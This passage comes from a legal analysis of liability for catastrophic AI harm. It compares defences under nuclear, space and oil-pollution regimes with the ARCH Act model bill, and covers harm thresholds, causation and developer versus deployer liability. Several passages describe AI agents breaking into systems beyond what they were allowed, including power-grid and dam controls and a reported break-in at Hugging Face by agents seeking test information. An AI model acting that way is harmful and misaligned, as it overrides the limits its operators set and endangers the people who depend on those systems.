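The search and clean-up cost almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and little more than a fifth of the full cost. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, report that negotiations began almost a year after the formal claim and that the settlement did not expressly acknowledge liability.

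Even without defences, the parties could still dispute what counted as damage. The treaty covers death, injury and loss of or damage to property, but Canada had spent most of the money finding debris before it could hurt anyone. Canada argued, reasonably, that land was damaged property if radioactive debris made it unfit for use, but no tribunal ruled on this. A similar dispute could arise if an AI agent got into a power company's control system and caused no blackouts, but the company spent $50 million making sure the agent was gone.

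### The nuclear conventions

Liability that a treaty calls "absolute" can still allow defences. Article IV of the Vienna Convention, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1963 Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1963), uses that word for the liability of a nuclear plant's operator, but excuses the operator for accidents directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. It also excuses the operator for accidents directly due to an exceptional natural disaster, unless national law provides otherwise. A court may, if its law allows, reduce or refuse compensation to victims who caused their own loss intentionally or through gross negligence.

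The Paris Convention, a separate treaty mainly among European countries, is stricter than the treaty that calls its liability "absolute", although it uses the milder-sounding term "liability without fault". The version now in force, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), keeps the exception for armed conflict but has none for natural disasters. An operator whose reactor failed in a record earthquake would therefore have to pay.

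Neither treaty excuses the operator from liability for damage caused by terrorism or sabotage in peacetime. Under the Paris Convention, the operator compensates the victims and may then try to recover the money from the individual who intentionally caused the damage. Few saboteurs could repay the cost of a nuclear accident, so the operator bears nearly all of that risk.

The 1969 convention on oil pollution, reproduced by the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, makes ship owners liable without fault but leaves them some defences. They are not liable for damage that results from war or an exceptional natural event, or that was wholly caused by a third party who intended it.

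| Regime | Natural disaster | War | Stranger's deliberate act | Victim's own fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rylands* in England | Defence, if extreme | Probably a defence, as a stranger's act | Defence, unless the defendant should have prevented it | Defence |
| Oil pollution, 1969 | Defence, if exceptional | Defence | Defence, if it was the whole cause | Defence |
| Vienna Convention, 1963 | Defence, if exceptional and national law does not remove it | Defence | No defence | Gross negligence or intent, if national law allows |
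| Paris Convention, as amended | No defence | Defence | No defence | Gross negligence or intent, if national law allows |
| Space objects, damage on the ground | No defence | No defence | No defence | Gross negligence or intent |
| *M.C. Mehta* | No defence | No defence, though the court did not mention war | No defence | No defence |

### Where the ARCH Act falls

The text of the ARCH Act, the model state bill on catastrophic AI harm, uses only the term "strict liability". That term describes the bill better than "absolute liability", which appears in the web address printed on it.

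Section 4(b) of the bill bars a developer from defending itself by showing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Carefulness is already no defence to strict liability, so the section mainly affects causation. A developer might otherwise argue that an autonomous agent's decision breaks the chain of causation, as a third party's deliberate crime can. The bill's findings also describe liability as independent of industry practice, and section 7(c) overrides terms of service that limit a developer's liability, so a user cannot waive a claim by accepting those terms.

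The bill does not mention natural disasters, war, human wrongdoers or the victim's own fault. Because it places frontier development under the state's existing common law on abnormally dangerous activities, a judge would probably fill these gaps from that law. Under the Second Restatement, which is stricter than *Rylands* here, a defendant stays liable even when an unexpected natural force, or another person's negligence or recklessness, triggers the accident. The rule does not cover harm that a third person causes intentionally, which is the case that matters most for AI.

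The bill also keeps proximate cause, the requirement that the link between conduct and harm be close enough for the law to recognise. Section 3(3) excludes developers whose contribution was too remote. Every regime in the table requires some causal link, so this requirement alone does not make liability under the bill less than absolute. But proximate cause is a flexible test, and a defendant can use it to revive the defence that a stranger caused the harm.

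A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that let anyone run a copy, has another way to avoid liability. Section 5(d) makes it liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of the release. If it could not have foreseen how strangers would modify the model, it can make an argument close to the one that section 4(b) forbids. A claimant might reply that the general rule in section 5(b) still covers all catastrophic harm, but courts often let a specific provision limit a general one.

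### Three hard examples

If criminals stole a model's weights in 2027 and used them in 2030 to shut down a power grid, the developer could plead the act of a stranger under English law, and the court would ask whether the developer's security had been good enough. By contrast, the Vienna Convention keeps a nuclear operator liable for accidents involving material stolen from its plant, and victims can bring claims for up to twenty years after the theft.

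Under the ARCH Act, the developer would be liable if the court accepted that the theft had not broken the causal chain. The limits for released weights would not protect the developer, because it did not release them. Oddly, if the grid failed in 2033 instead, six years after the weights got out, a developer whose weights were stolen could still be liable, while one that had deliberately published them would probably not be. Publishing weights has benefits that theft lacks, which may justify some leniency, but the bill gives no reason for the difference.

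In the second example, a terrorist group uses a public model to help make a pathogen that kills 200 people. A nuclear operator would have to pay for the equivalent attack on its plant. Under *Mehta*, a stranger's act is no defence either, although the phrase "an accident in the operation" of a business fits a customer's planned murder poorly. Under the ARCH Act's text, liability would depend on proximate cause. The claimants could cite the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, which gives help with a bioweapon as its example of catastrophic harm, and the Alaskan explosives case, in which burglars set off the blast, but a judge would not have to follow either. If the institute wants developers to pay for misuse, it should add a sentence to the bill stating that a third party's deliberate act neither excuses the developer nor breaks the causal chain.

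In the third example, a hostile state's military hackers disable the safeguards around an AI agent during a war, and the agent damages hospitals in a neighbouring country. Under either nuclear convention, the operator would escape liability only if the accident was "directly due" to hostilities. A developer that left the agent running for three weeks after discovering the attack would have trouble meeting that test. It would also have to prove that the attack counted as hostilities and who the hackers were, which is difficult because governments seldom admit to such operations.

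Under the space treaty, a country whose satellite crashes because an enemy attacked it owes that enemy nothing for the damage, because the enemy caused the crash on purpose, but it must compensate a neutral country in full. Under *Mehta*, an AI developer in the same position would presumably have to compensate everyone. The ARCH Act has no rule for war, and a judge might well decide that the attack was the real cause of the harm.

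### The case for removing the defences, and the case against

The best argument for absolute liability is certainty. Each defence gives the company's lawyers something to litigate, usually with evidence that only the company has. After a catastrophe, thousands of claimants might have to wait while experts disputed whether a hacker worked for a foreign army or whether anyone could have foreseen the storm. Victims, insurers and the company could plan more easily if liability didn't depend on the answers. Removing defences doesn't guarantee a quick settlement, since the Cosmos 954 claim took more than three years to settle even though it was modest and almost no defences were available. But a dispute over only the amount owed is still narrower than one that also covers whether the company is liable.

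The argument for absolute liability is strongest against the defence that a stranger caused the harm, because a rule that excused developers whenever a criminal was involved would exclude many of the cases it was meant to cover.

Opponents reply that allowing some defences does not reduce safety. If no precaution could have prevented an accident, making the company pay for it will not lead to better precautions. Suppose that, however much the developer spends on security, an enemy attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of releasing a model and causing $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year, and liability cannot reduce it by making the developer more careful.

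Absolute liability can affect whether a developer runs a model at all. If the model earns $6 million a year and carries $10 million of expected harm, society would be better off if the developer switched it off, but a developer that can plead war as a defence has no financial reason to do so. This is Posner's argument for strict liability, and it applies to wars and earthquakes as well as to unexplained accidents. It assumes that someone can estimate the probability of the harm, which is harder for a war than for an earthquake.

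The other objection is that it seems unfair to make a company pay for an enemy's bombs when its government was supposed to keep the enemy out. Bhagwati would answer that someone has to bear the loss, and that the company, unlike the victims, chose the activity and profits from it. This is persuasive if the danger comes mainly from the company's technology, as when a minor cyberattack releases a catastrophic agent, but much less so if a missile that destroys a data centre would have killed the same people in any building.

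A defence for the victim's own fault is easier to justify, because victims can sometimes prevent harm too. A power company that expected full compensation whatever it did would have less reason to keep AI agents away from its controls. The nuclear and space treaties allow this defence only for gross negligence or intent, so victims who make ordinary mistakes are still compensated. An AI liability law could copy that limit and the nuclear treaties' exception for war, and allow no other defences. That would be stricter than the ARCH Act as drafted, but less strict than *Mehta*.

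## What counts as a catastrophic harm and how it is traced to an AI system

Removing defences helps only claimants whose losses the law covers. Most AI liability proposals cover only harm above a certain size, and claimants must still prove that a model caused it.

### The thresholds in use

American proposals tend to set the threshold for catastrophic harm at 50 or 100 casualties or $1 billion of damage, but the consequences of reaching it vary widely. The last row of the table gives an older nuclear rule for comparison.

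| Law or proposal | People | Money | Other conditions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | 100 deaths, or 500 substantial injuries or illnesses | Over $1 billion of property damage | None, and significant disruption of critical infrastructure qualifies by itself | Developer is strictly liable |
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion of "damages to rights in property" | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting alone in a way that would be a crime | Developer can escape liability |
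| Anthropic's draft federal bill | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion of damage | A foreseeable, near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model | A judge can halt the model |
| House discussion draft | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion of property damage | A weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or harmful autonomous action | Developer must cover the risk in a published safety plan |
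| US nuclear rule | Five deaths or hospitalisations within 30 days | $5 million of damage, or one of two smaller tests | A substantial release of radiation | Operator loses most defences |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), usually called SB 3444, uses figures close to the ARCH Act's but for the opposite purpose. It would shield developers that met certain conditions from liability for the largest harms, so such a developer could be liable for 99 deaths but not for 100. The bill went back to the state Senate's Assignments Committee in May 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

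Under Anthropic's proposal, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model whose risk met the threshold, according to Baker Botts' law firm summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The judge would assess what might happen without having to count victims, and the threshold has no role in damages. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the House draft uses nearly the same figures to define the risks a developer must plan for.

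Legislators accept a much lower threshold when developers only have to report an incident. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes another Illinois bill, under which a loss of control that injures one person is reportable.

Small differences in wording could decide a case. An attack that killed 60 people and seriously injured 40 would reach the Illinois threshold, which combines deaths and serious injuries, but not the ARCH Act's, which counts them separately. If 99 people died and 450 were injured, the ARCH Act would apply only if the judge agreed that the dead had also suffered a "substantial physical injury", which would bring the number of injured to 549.

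### Extraordinary nuclear occurrences

American nuclear law has used a threshold of this kind since 1966. An accident above it is an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The U.S. Code lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) require nuclear operators' insurance policies and indemnity agreements to waive certain defences for such accidents, including the defence that the operator was not at fault. In effect, operators are strictly liable once an accident is serious enough. Victims must still prove their injury, its cause and the amount of their loss.

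eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* sets out a two-part test. The NRC must find a substantial release of radiation outside the plant, and it must find that substantial damage has resulted or probably will. If it opens a case and does not decide within 90 days, the accident doesn't count, although it can extend the deadline. The damage figures date from 1968. Five million dollars then would be more than $40 million now, which is still a small fraction of the $1 billion in the AI proposals.

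The best-known test of the rule came after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Five local residents asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to declare the accident an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, and in April 1980 it declined. The NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) describes how the agency had trouble applying its own criteria because medical tests for radiation injury were inconclusive and it could not quickly estimate the losses from reduced business and lower house prices. By 2000 the payments for damages and expenses, mostly for evacuation, had passed $70 million. That was 14 times the damage threshold, but the accident also had to meet the radiation test to qualify.

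The residents had also asked for easier criteria. The NRC proposed three alternatives in 1985 and withdrew them all in 2000. One objection was that a lower threshold would make insurance more expensive and perhaps unavailable. The $70 million shows that victims can get money without the special rule, but an AI developer might not have an insurer ready to pay for an evacuation.

### Critical AI Occurrences

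Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works for an AI insurance company, adapted the nuclear idea in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024). He proposes making developers of frontier models strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He suggests that the criteria could be the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) and who or what the event affected.

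Trout's definition goes further than the nuclear rule because it includes near misses. The NRC can count radiation doses that people could have received, but only in the first part of its test, and it must still find that substantial damage happened or probably will. Under Trout's definition, an AI agent that got into a dam's controls and stopped by chance before opening the gates could trigger strict liability, even if the only loss was a $300,000 repair bill. The developer would pay only for that repair.

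Near misses are presumably much more common than catastrophes, so a developer would start paying before anything terrible happened, and insurers would have some claims to learn from. The drawback is that the word "easily" is open to dispute. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a claimant could say that hundreds of agents able to enter one company's servers could have entered a hospital's. OpenAI could reply that the agents were looking for information about a test and were not targeting hospitals. Trout doesn't settle who would decide this, and his proposal would need a body like the NRC to do it.

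### Ninety-nine deaths

Suppose that damages are $5 million per death, and that families have a 40% chance of winning if they must prove negligence. With 99 deaths, the developer's expected bill is 99 × $5 million × 0.4, or $198 million. With 100 deaths the ARCH Act applies, and if causation is clear the bill is $500 million. The hundredth death adds $302 million, so the developer would have reason to spend a great deal on experts to show that one of the victims was already dying of heart disease.

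The ARCH Act also doesn't assign anyone to count the deaths. Each family sues in whatever court has jurisdiction, so one jury could find 98 deaths and another 103. The first family to sue may not know how many others there are. Legislators could avoid much of this by having an agency decide once, for every claimant, whether the event qualifies. A single decision would be better than contradictory verdicts even if the agency were slow, as Three Mile Island suggests it might be.

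Another solution is to have no threshold, as with the ordinary rule for abnormally dangerous activities. A threshold limits an unusually severe rule to the cases that justify it, but any number will exclude some families whose losses fall just below it. The ARCH Act preserves those families' other claims.

Counting over twelve months creates a different problem, because the ARCH Act adds up deaths from separate events if the models belong to one developer. If a chatbot has 500 million users and contributes to one death a year for every 5 million of them, for example through bad medical advice, it reaches 100 deaths without anything that most people would call a catastrophe. A competitor's chatbot that is twenty times as deadly but has only 20 million users would contribute to 80 deaths and stay below the threshold.

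There is a case for adding up deaths over a year, because 100 deaths are as bad spread over a year as they are in one afternoon. But doing so fits poorly with the reasons for treating catastrophes separately. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces already encourage care over small risks and accidents to a product's own customers, and that companies most need extra discipline over catastrophic harm to outsiders. The deaths in a yearly total for chatbots are mostly those of customers.

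Using a yearly total also means that the liability standard for a death can change after it happens. A claim over a death in January might require proof of negligence until December, when the hundredth death of the year makes strict liability apply to all of them. A family that settled in June would have accepted too little. Developers would have a reason to settle early and confidentially, which would also make it harder for later claimants to prove how many people had died.

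### Financial losses and elections

If an AI agent manipulated share prices and investors lost $5 billion, it would not have damaged any property in the ordinary sense, so the ARCH Act's $1 billion test would probably not apply. The Illinois wording, "damages to rights in property", could cover more, perhaps including stolen money.

The ARCH Act's infrastructure test might cover some financial disasters, since it requires no minimum loss. A day-long failure of the banks' payment system could qualify even if it cost only $200 million. But the bill doesn't specify whether a shopkeeper who lost a day's sales could recover that purely financial loss. The Future of Life Institute could remove the doubt by listing the kinds of loss the bill covers.

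Harm to democratic institutions mostly falls outside all these definitions. The US government has classed election systems as critical infrastructure since 2017, so an agent that wiped the voter rolls could trigger the ARCH Act, but a model that flooded voters with convincing lies would not, even if it changed the result. Damages would be a poor remedy anyway, because no court can say what a lost election is worth to a voter. Under the ARCH Act, a state attorney general could seek an injunction and civil penalties for an attack on infrastructure, for which the bill lifts its usual limit of $5 million per violation.

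### But-for cause

In an American civil case, the claimant has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. For causation, the usual starting point is whether the harm would have happened anyway, which is known as the but-for test.

Strict liability makes this test somewhat easier to meet. In a negligence case, the claimant compares what happened with what would have happened if the developer had been careful, so he may have to prove that a better filter would have stopped the criminal. In a strict liability case, he can instead compare it with what would have happened if the developer had not released the model.

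When an agent acts on its own, the main difficulty is identifying it. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that many AI harms, unlike those of climate change, should be traceable to a particular system. This is true if the developer keeps records of its agents' actions and someone can match those records with the victim's network logs, as happened after the Hugging Face break-in. Harms are much less traceable when a criminal runs a stolen or downloaded model on their own computer.

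When a person misuses a model, it may be clear which model was used but not what it contributed to the harm. Florida prosecutors are investigating whether ChatGPT helped a student accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, the state's attorney general says ChatGPT answered questions about where to find the most students and what type of gun to use. Even if that is right, a student could learn where his campus is busiest by walking around it. A court might find that the shooting would have happened without ChatGPT's answers, even if it condemned them.

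### Several models

If a criminal uses one model to plan an attack and another to write the code, and he needed both, each model is a but-for cause of the harm. If either model alone would have been enough, the but-for test gives the absurd result that neither caused the harm, so courts make an exception and treat both as causes.

The hardest case is when the criminal had accounts with three developers and nobody knows which model gave the crucial answer. In 1948 the Supreme Court of California heard a case in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and only one of them could have hit his eye. The court required each hunter to prove that he was not responsible. But both hunters had done something wrong, and a court may hesitate to apply the rule to developers whose only relevant act was to release a model. The ARCH Act's provisions on shared liability cover developers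 in one "chain of development", such as a company that releases a model and another that retrains it, but not three competitors whose models a criminal used.

### Proximate cause and criminals

The claimant must show proximate cause as well as but-for cause, because but-for cause alone could make even a criminal's schoolteachers liable for the crime. To decide proximate cause, courts usually ask whether the harm was one of the foreseeable risks that made the conduct dangerous. Abungu (2026) proposes that judges use simple rules favourable to claimants when deciding whether a developer owed a duty, and examine foreseeability in detail only when deciding breach and proximate cause. Strict liability does not require breach, so nearly all of the argument about foreseeability would move to proximate cause.

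The Institute for Law & AI warns that courts may treat someone's alteration of a model, as well as their crime, as breaking the chain of causation. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill usefully limits "substantial alteration" to changes the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. Removing a public model's refusals would hardly qualify, because developers know that people do it. SB 3444 defines its harms as those a model "caused or materially enabled" in order to grant an exemption, but the same words in a liability law would make it harder to argue that help with someone else's crime never counts.

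### A biological attack

Suppose a man with some training in biology spends six weeks asking a public AI model for help making a pathogen. The model refuses to answer most of his questions but explains a published paper and why his early attempts failed. He releases the pathogen at a conference, 130 people die, and their families sue the developer under the ARCH Act.

The families have to show that he would probably have failed without the model. Suppose experts agree that someone like him would succeed 10% of the time alone and 40% of the time with the model. If the model never ruins an attack that would have worked, 10 of every 40 successes with the model would have happened anyway. The chance that the model made the difference is therefore 30/40, or 75%, so the families win on this point.

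If the attacker had a 25% chance of success alone and a 40% chance with the model, the probability that the model made the difference is 15/40, or 37.5%, and the plaintiffs lose. In general, if the chance of success is *b* alone and *m* with the model, that probability is (*m* − *b*)/*m*. The model more likely than not made the difference only if *m* is more than twice *b*. American courts have used the same doubling test in suits over toxic chemicals. A developer whose model raised the chance from 25% to 40% in every such case would never pay, although it was responsible for three in eight of the successful attacks.

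Nobody could estimate these percentages with much confidence, so the court would want more direct evidence. The developer's complete logs would be the most valuable, because they would show each question, answer and refusal with its time. If the man's notebook recorded four failed attempts with the same mistake, and he succeeded two days after an answer from the model identified it, the families would have a strong case whatever the averages were. His search history, purchases and messages would show what other help he had.

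The court would also have to compare the model's answers with freely available information. Producing a textbook that contains the same fact isn't enough for the developer, because the man might never have found it or realised that it applied to him. Experts could give people with training similar to his a harmless task of comparable difficulty, let half use the model and the other half only the internet, and compare the results. The developer may have run such an experiment before release, and if so, the families should ask for the results.

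The developer might also argue that the user who caused the harm would otherwise have used a competitor's model. If courts accepted this argument from every developer, three companies with equally dangerous models could each escape liability by pointing to the other two. Judges would probably resist it, since a person who shoots someone can't defend himself by showing that another gunman was waiting to do the same. But the argument is stronger if the user had already got the same answer elsewhere.

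Proximate cause should be easier to prove. Developers test their models for this danger, so they can hardly call it unforeseeable, though they would still argue that a mass murderer's decision breaks the chain of causation.

### Reversing the burden of proof

The Future of Life Institute (2026) defends the ARCH Act by arguing that "victims can't prove what they can't see", because the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. The same reasoning supports helping claimants prove causation, but the bill contains no presumption of causation, so the families in the example would still depend on the developer's logs.

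The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets a court presume that a defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. The court can also presume causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had produced the AI system's harmful output. The defendant could rebut any of these presumptions.

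The broadest version for AI would require the developer to prove that its model made no difference whenever a criminal had used it. The developer would then pay for harm it didn't cause. If the model raised the man's chances of success only from 25% to 40%, it would have made the difference in three of every eight successful attacks, but a developer that couldn't prove what would have happened without it would pay for all eight. Lawyers would also look for a rich developer to sue after every disaster, since almost every criminal will soon have used a chatbot for something.

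One compromise is proportional liability, under which the developer would owe 37.5% of the damages in that case. Some American courts do something similar when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival. Proportional liability matches what the developer pays to the harm it causes, but depends on percentages that experts will dispute.

A narrower presumption seems better. The claimant would have to show that the criminal used the model for a step that mattered, and the developer would then have to produce its logs and show that the model's help made no difference. If the developer had deleted the logs, the presumption would stand. This rule would reduce privacy, because developers would keep everyone's conversations for years in case one user committed murder. It would also disadvantage developers that publish their models' weights, because they have no logs to produce and could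 rarely rebut the presumption.

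## Which companies pay: developers, deployers and joint liability

Several companies may be involved in one AI accident. One trains a base model that others can adapt to many uses, another fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular job), and a third deploys the result. The law can make one company liable for all the damages, let victims collect the full amount from any of them, or make each company pay only its own share.

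### One accident under three rules

Suppose a software company fine-tunes a developer's base model to prescribe drugs and accidentally weakens the model's safeguard against dangerous doses. A hospital group connects the product to its drug pumps and, to save money, stops having nurses approve doses at night. Over one weekend, 120 patients die. At $5 million per death, the damages come to $600 million. A judge assigns 50% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the software company and 20% to the hospital group. The developer can afford the whole sum, but the software company has only $30 million and the hospital group $200 million, and neither has insurance.

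Under channelling, one party owes the full $600 million and the victims cannot sue the others. Under joint and several liability, the victims can demand the full amount from any liable party, which must then seek the others' shares through a claim for contribution. Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own percentage.

| Rule | Developer pays | Software company pays | Hospital group pays | Families receive |
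|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channelling to the developer | $600m | $0 | $0 | $600m |
| Channelling to the hospital group | $0 | $0 | $200m | $200m |
| Joint and several, with contribution | $450m | $30m | $120m | $600m |
| Proportionate shares | $300m | $30m | $120m | $450m |

The software company owes $180 million but has only $30 million. Joint and several liability makes the developer pay the remaining $150 million, while proportionate liability leaves the families without it. Many American states have limited joint and several liability since the 1980s because it can make a rich defendant with a small share of the liability pay the other defendants' shares. That is a fair complaint if the defendant barely contributed to the harm, but the families did not contribute to it.

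The 50, 30 and 20 percent shares also cannot be measured. The patients would have lived if any one of the three companies had acted differently, so each company was a but-for cause of all 120 deaths. The families' compensation depends on those shares under proportionate liability, whereas joint and several liability lets the companies argue about them among themselves after the families are paid.

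### Why nuclear law picks one party

The nuclear conventions channel liability to the plant's operator. If a supplier's faulty valve causes a meltdown, the victims sue the operator and don't have to find out which of several hundred contractors was to blame. Only the operator needs insurance against injury to the public. Without this rule, every contractor would want its own policy for the same accident, and insurers would have to divide the limited amount they will risk on one plant among all those policies. A small company might also refuse to sell a $50,000 valve if the sale could expose it to a $5 billion claim.

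The drawback is that the valve's maker no longer pays when the valve fails, so it has less reason to make a good one. The operator can inspect parts and choose its suppliers carefully, but it cannot see everything that happens in their factories.

An AI developer resembles a reactor's manufacturer more than its operator, so a law that channels liability to developers does the opposite of nuclear law, which channels it to operators. There is a good reason for the difference: a nuclear plant has one licensed operator, which controls the site and can buy insurance, whereas a popular AI model usually has one developer and thousands of deployers, many of them small. In the example, channelling liability to the hospital group would leave the families with a third of their damages.

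### India's two nuclear liability laws

India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 took a middle course. It directed victims' claims to the operator but let the operator recover the money from others (a "right of recourse"). According to PRS Legislative Research, an Indian research organisation, the operator could do this if a contract allowed it, if defective equipment or materials had led to the accident, or if someone had deliberately caused the damage. The ground for defective equipment was unusual because, as Mondaq's *SHANTI Act 2025* explains, it applied whether or not the supplier had agreed to it in a contract.

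The clause gave suppliers a reason to take care, but it also kept some of them out of India. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes the suppliers' liability as open-ended and as a key factor in foreign reactor companies' reluctance to enter the market. "Open-ended" seems too strong for the right of recourse by itself, because the operator could recover only what it had paid, and the 2010 Act limited that to 15 billion rupees (about $160 million) for a large reactor. Even so, a company that sold a small part, such as a valve, could be liable for far more than the sale was worth.

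In December 2025 India's Parliament replaced the 2010 Act with the SHANTI Act, which also opened the industry to private companies. Section 16 of the new act allows recourse only under an express contract or for intentional misconduct, according to Energetica India's *India’s SHANTI Act*, so defective equipment is no longer a ground. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* adds that the bill rules out other tort claims against operators, which the 2010 Act had allowed.

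Rathore (2026), in *Shared Liability*, objects that the old clause was a critical incentive for suppliers to improve safety, and proposes that operators and suppliers share liability. The reasoning about incentives is sound, but India's experience hardly tests it, because a clause that deters foreign companies from building reactors in India does nothing for the safety of the reactors they might have built there. An operator can also still negotiate for recourse, and may get it if it has several possible suppliers, though probably not if it needs a particular company's reactor design.

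Channelling and joint liability can coexist. According to Mondaq, the SHANTI Act makes two operators jointly and severally liable if both contribute to an accident and nobody can separate the damage each caused. The ARCH Act has a similar rule for AI developers.

### The ARCH Act's rules

The ARCH Act makes frontier developers jointly and severally liable for a catastrophe and exempts everyone else. Its chain of development can include the base model's developer, any developer that materially improved the model, and any that released its weights. A developer that pays can seek contribution from the others. The judge considers how much each developer added to the model's capabilities, how much it influenced the model's deployment, and how close its actions were to the harm.

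A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold each state can change, and also develops or controls a frontier model. The software company in the example has presumably never trained anything on that scale, so it would owe nothing under the act, even though its fine-tuning weakened the safeguard. The developer would pay the $600 million and have no other frontier developer to claim contribution from. If a rival frontier laboratory had done the fine-tuning, both would be liable. The definition can also cover individuals with day-to-day control of a developer.

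The exemption covers deployers, companies that build products on a model, resellers, cloud providers, suppliers of data and tools, universities and end users. A company loses it if it is under common control with the developer through day-to-day management, so a cloud provider that only owns shares in a developer would keep the exemption.

The exemption applies only to claims under the ARCH Act. The families could still sue the hospital group in negligence for dropping the nurses' checks. They might have another claim if the state had also passed the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which makes developers, distributors and deployers of a defective model jointly and severally liable, to the extent that each was a proximate cause of the harm. The hospital group could then be exempt under one of the institute's bills and jointly liable under the other for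 the same deaths. The institute tells lawmakers in its summary of the ARCH Act that liability "falls only on frontier AI developers", but that would not be true in a state that passed both bills.

The institute complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which have little ability to test or repair the underlying model. Section 7(c) of the ARCH Act therefore cancels any term that requires someone other than a frontier developer to reimburse a frontier developer for liability under the act. The developer could still raise its prices to cover the expected damages. That would be acceptable, because customers who pay more for a dangerous model have a reason to use it less. The ban is easy to defend when the customer is a startup with 20 employees, but harder when it is a large bank that would happily accept the risk in return for a discount, especially as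 victims could sue the developer anyway.

A more serious problem is that the bill provides for contribution only from other developers. A developer that had paid for the hospital group's carelessness might be able to recover the money from the group under the state's ordinary law of contribution, which section 8 seems to preserve. But a judge could decide that the exemption rules this out. The developer would then be worse off than an Indian nuclear operator, which can negotiate a right of recourse in its contracts.

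### Bills that keep deployers liable

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is based on product liability and is not limited to catastrophic harm. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from a defective AI system. A deployer would be liable as if it were a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. It might also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm.

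In the example, the software company would count as a developer, because the bill's definition sets no minimum amount of computing. The hospital group's position is less clear. A substantial modification is a change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, so turning off the requirement for nurses' approval would not be one if the product came with a switch for it. Turning it off might be intentional misuse if the instructions forbade unsupervised dosing. If it was neither a substantial modification nor intentional misuse, the judge would have to dismiss the claim against the hospital group as long as the developer was in the case and could pay. Any claim for ordinary carelessness would have to rest on state law.

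The rule that deployers must pay when developers cannot could have perverse results after a catastrophe, because developers are less likely to be able to pay for larger harms. A hospital that bought a product off the shelf and followed every instruction could owe whatever the developer would have owed, and could seek reimbursement only from a bankrupt company. The rule makes more sense for smaller harms, since it gives hospitals a reason to check a developer's finances before buying. For the largest harms, an article in Lawfare proposes making rival developers cover what one of them cannot pay.

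The bill's section on joint fault also muddles joint and several liability with proportionate shares. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The sponsors need to choose one rule, because in a case like the hospital's the difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the families.

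In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) traces the draft's liability rules to the AI LEAD Act. Her office's summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the same two grounds for suing deployers. Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) reports that developers and deployers that both contributed to a harm would be jointly and severally liable, and that courts would not enforce contracts that unreasonably limited liability.

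The draft has made little visible progress. Blackburn still called it a discussion draft in a September article, *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), criticises the draft for creating a federal right to sue in a field that state law has traditionally governed, but welcomes a liability provision that would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits.

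### Who can prevent the harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 for placing liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, this is probably the developer, which can filter the training data and the model's answers once for all its customers. For example, the developer might spend $20 million on this, while 5,000 deployers spending $50,000 each on their own filters would spend $250 million. The Future of Life Institute says developers also have nearly exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is safe.

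But the developer doesn't know that a hospital group plans to save money on its night shift, and it cannot send nurses to the wards. The hospital can guard against that danger at lower cost. Likewise, a bank that lets an AI agent make payments can set a limit on each payment in an afternoon.

Both companies often need to take care. Suppose that the prescribing product causes $12 million of expected harm a year if neither company takes precautions. If the developer spends $4 million on tests, the expected harm falls by $6 million. If the hospital group spends $1 million on nurses' time, it falls by another $3 million, so both precautions are worth their cost.

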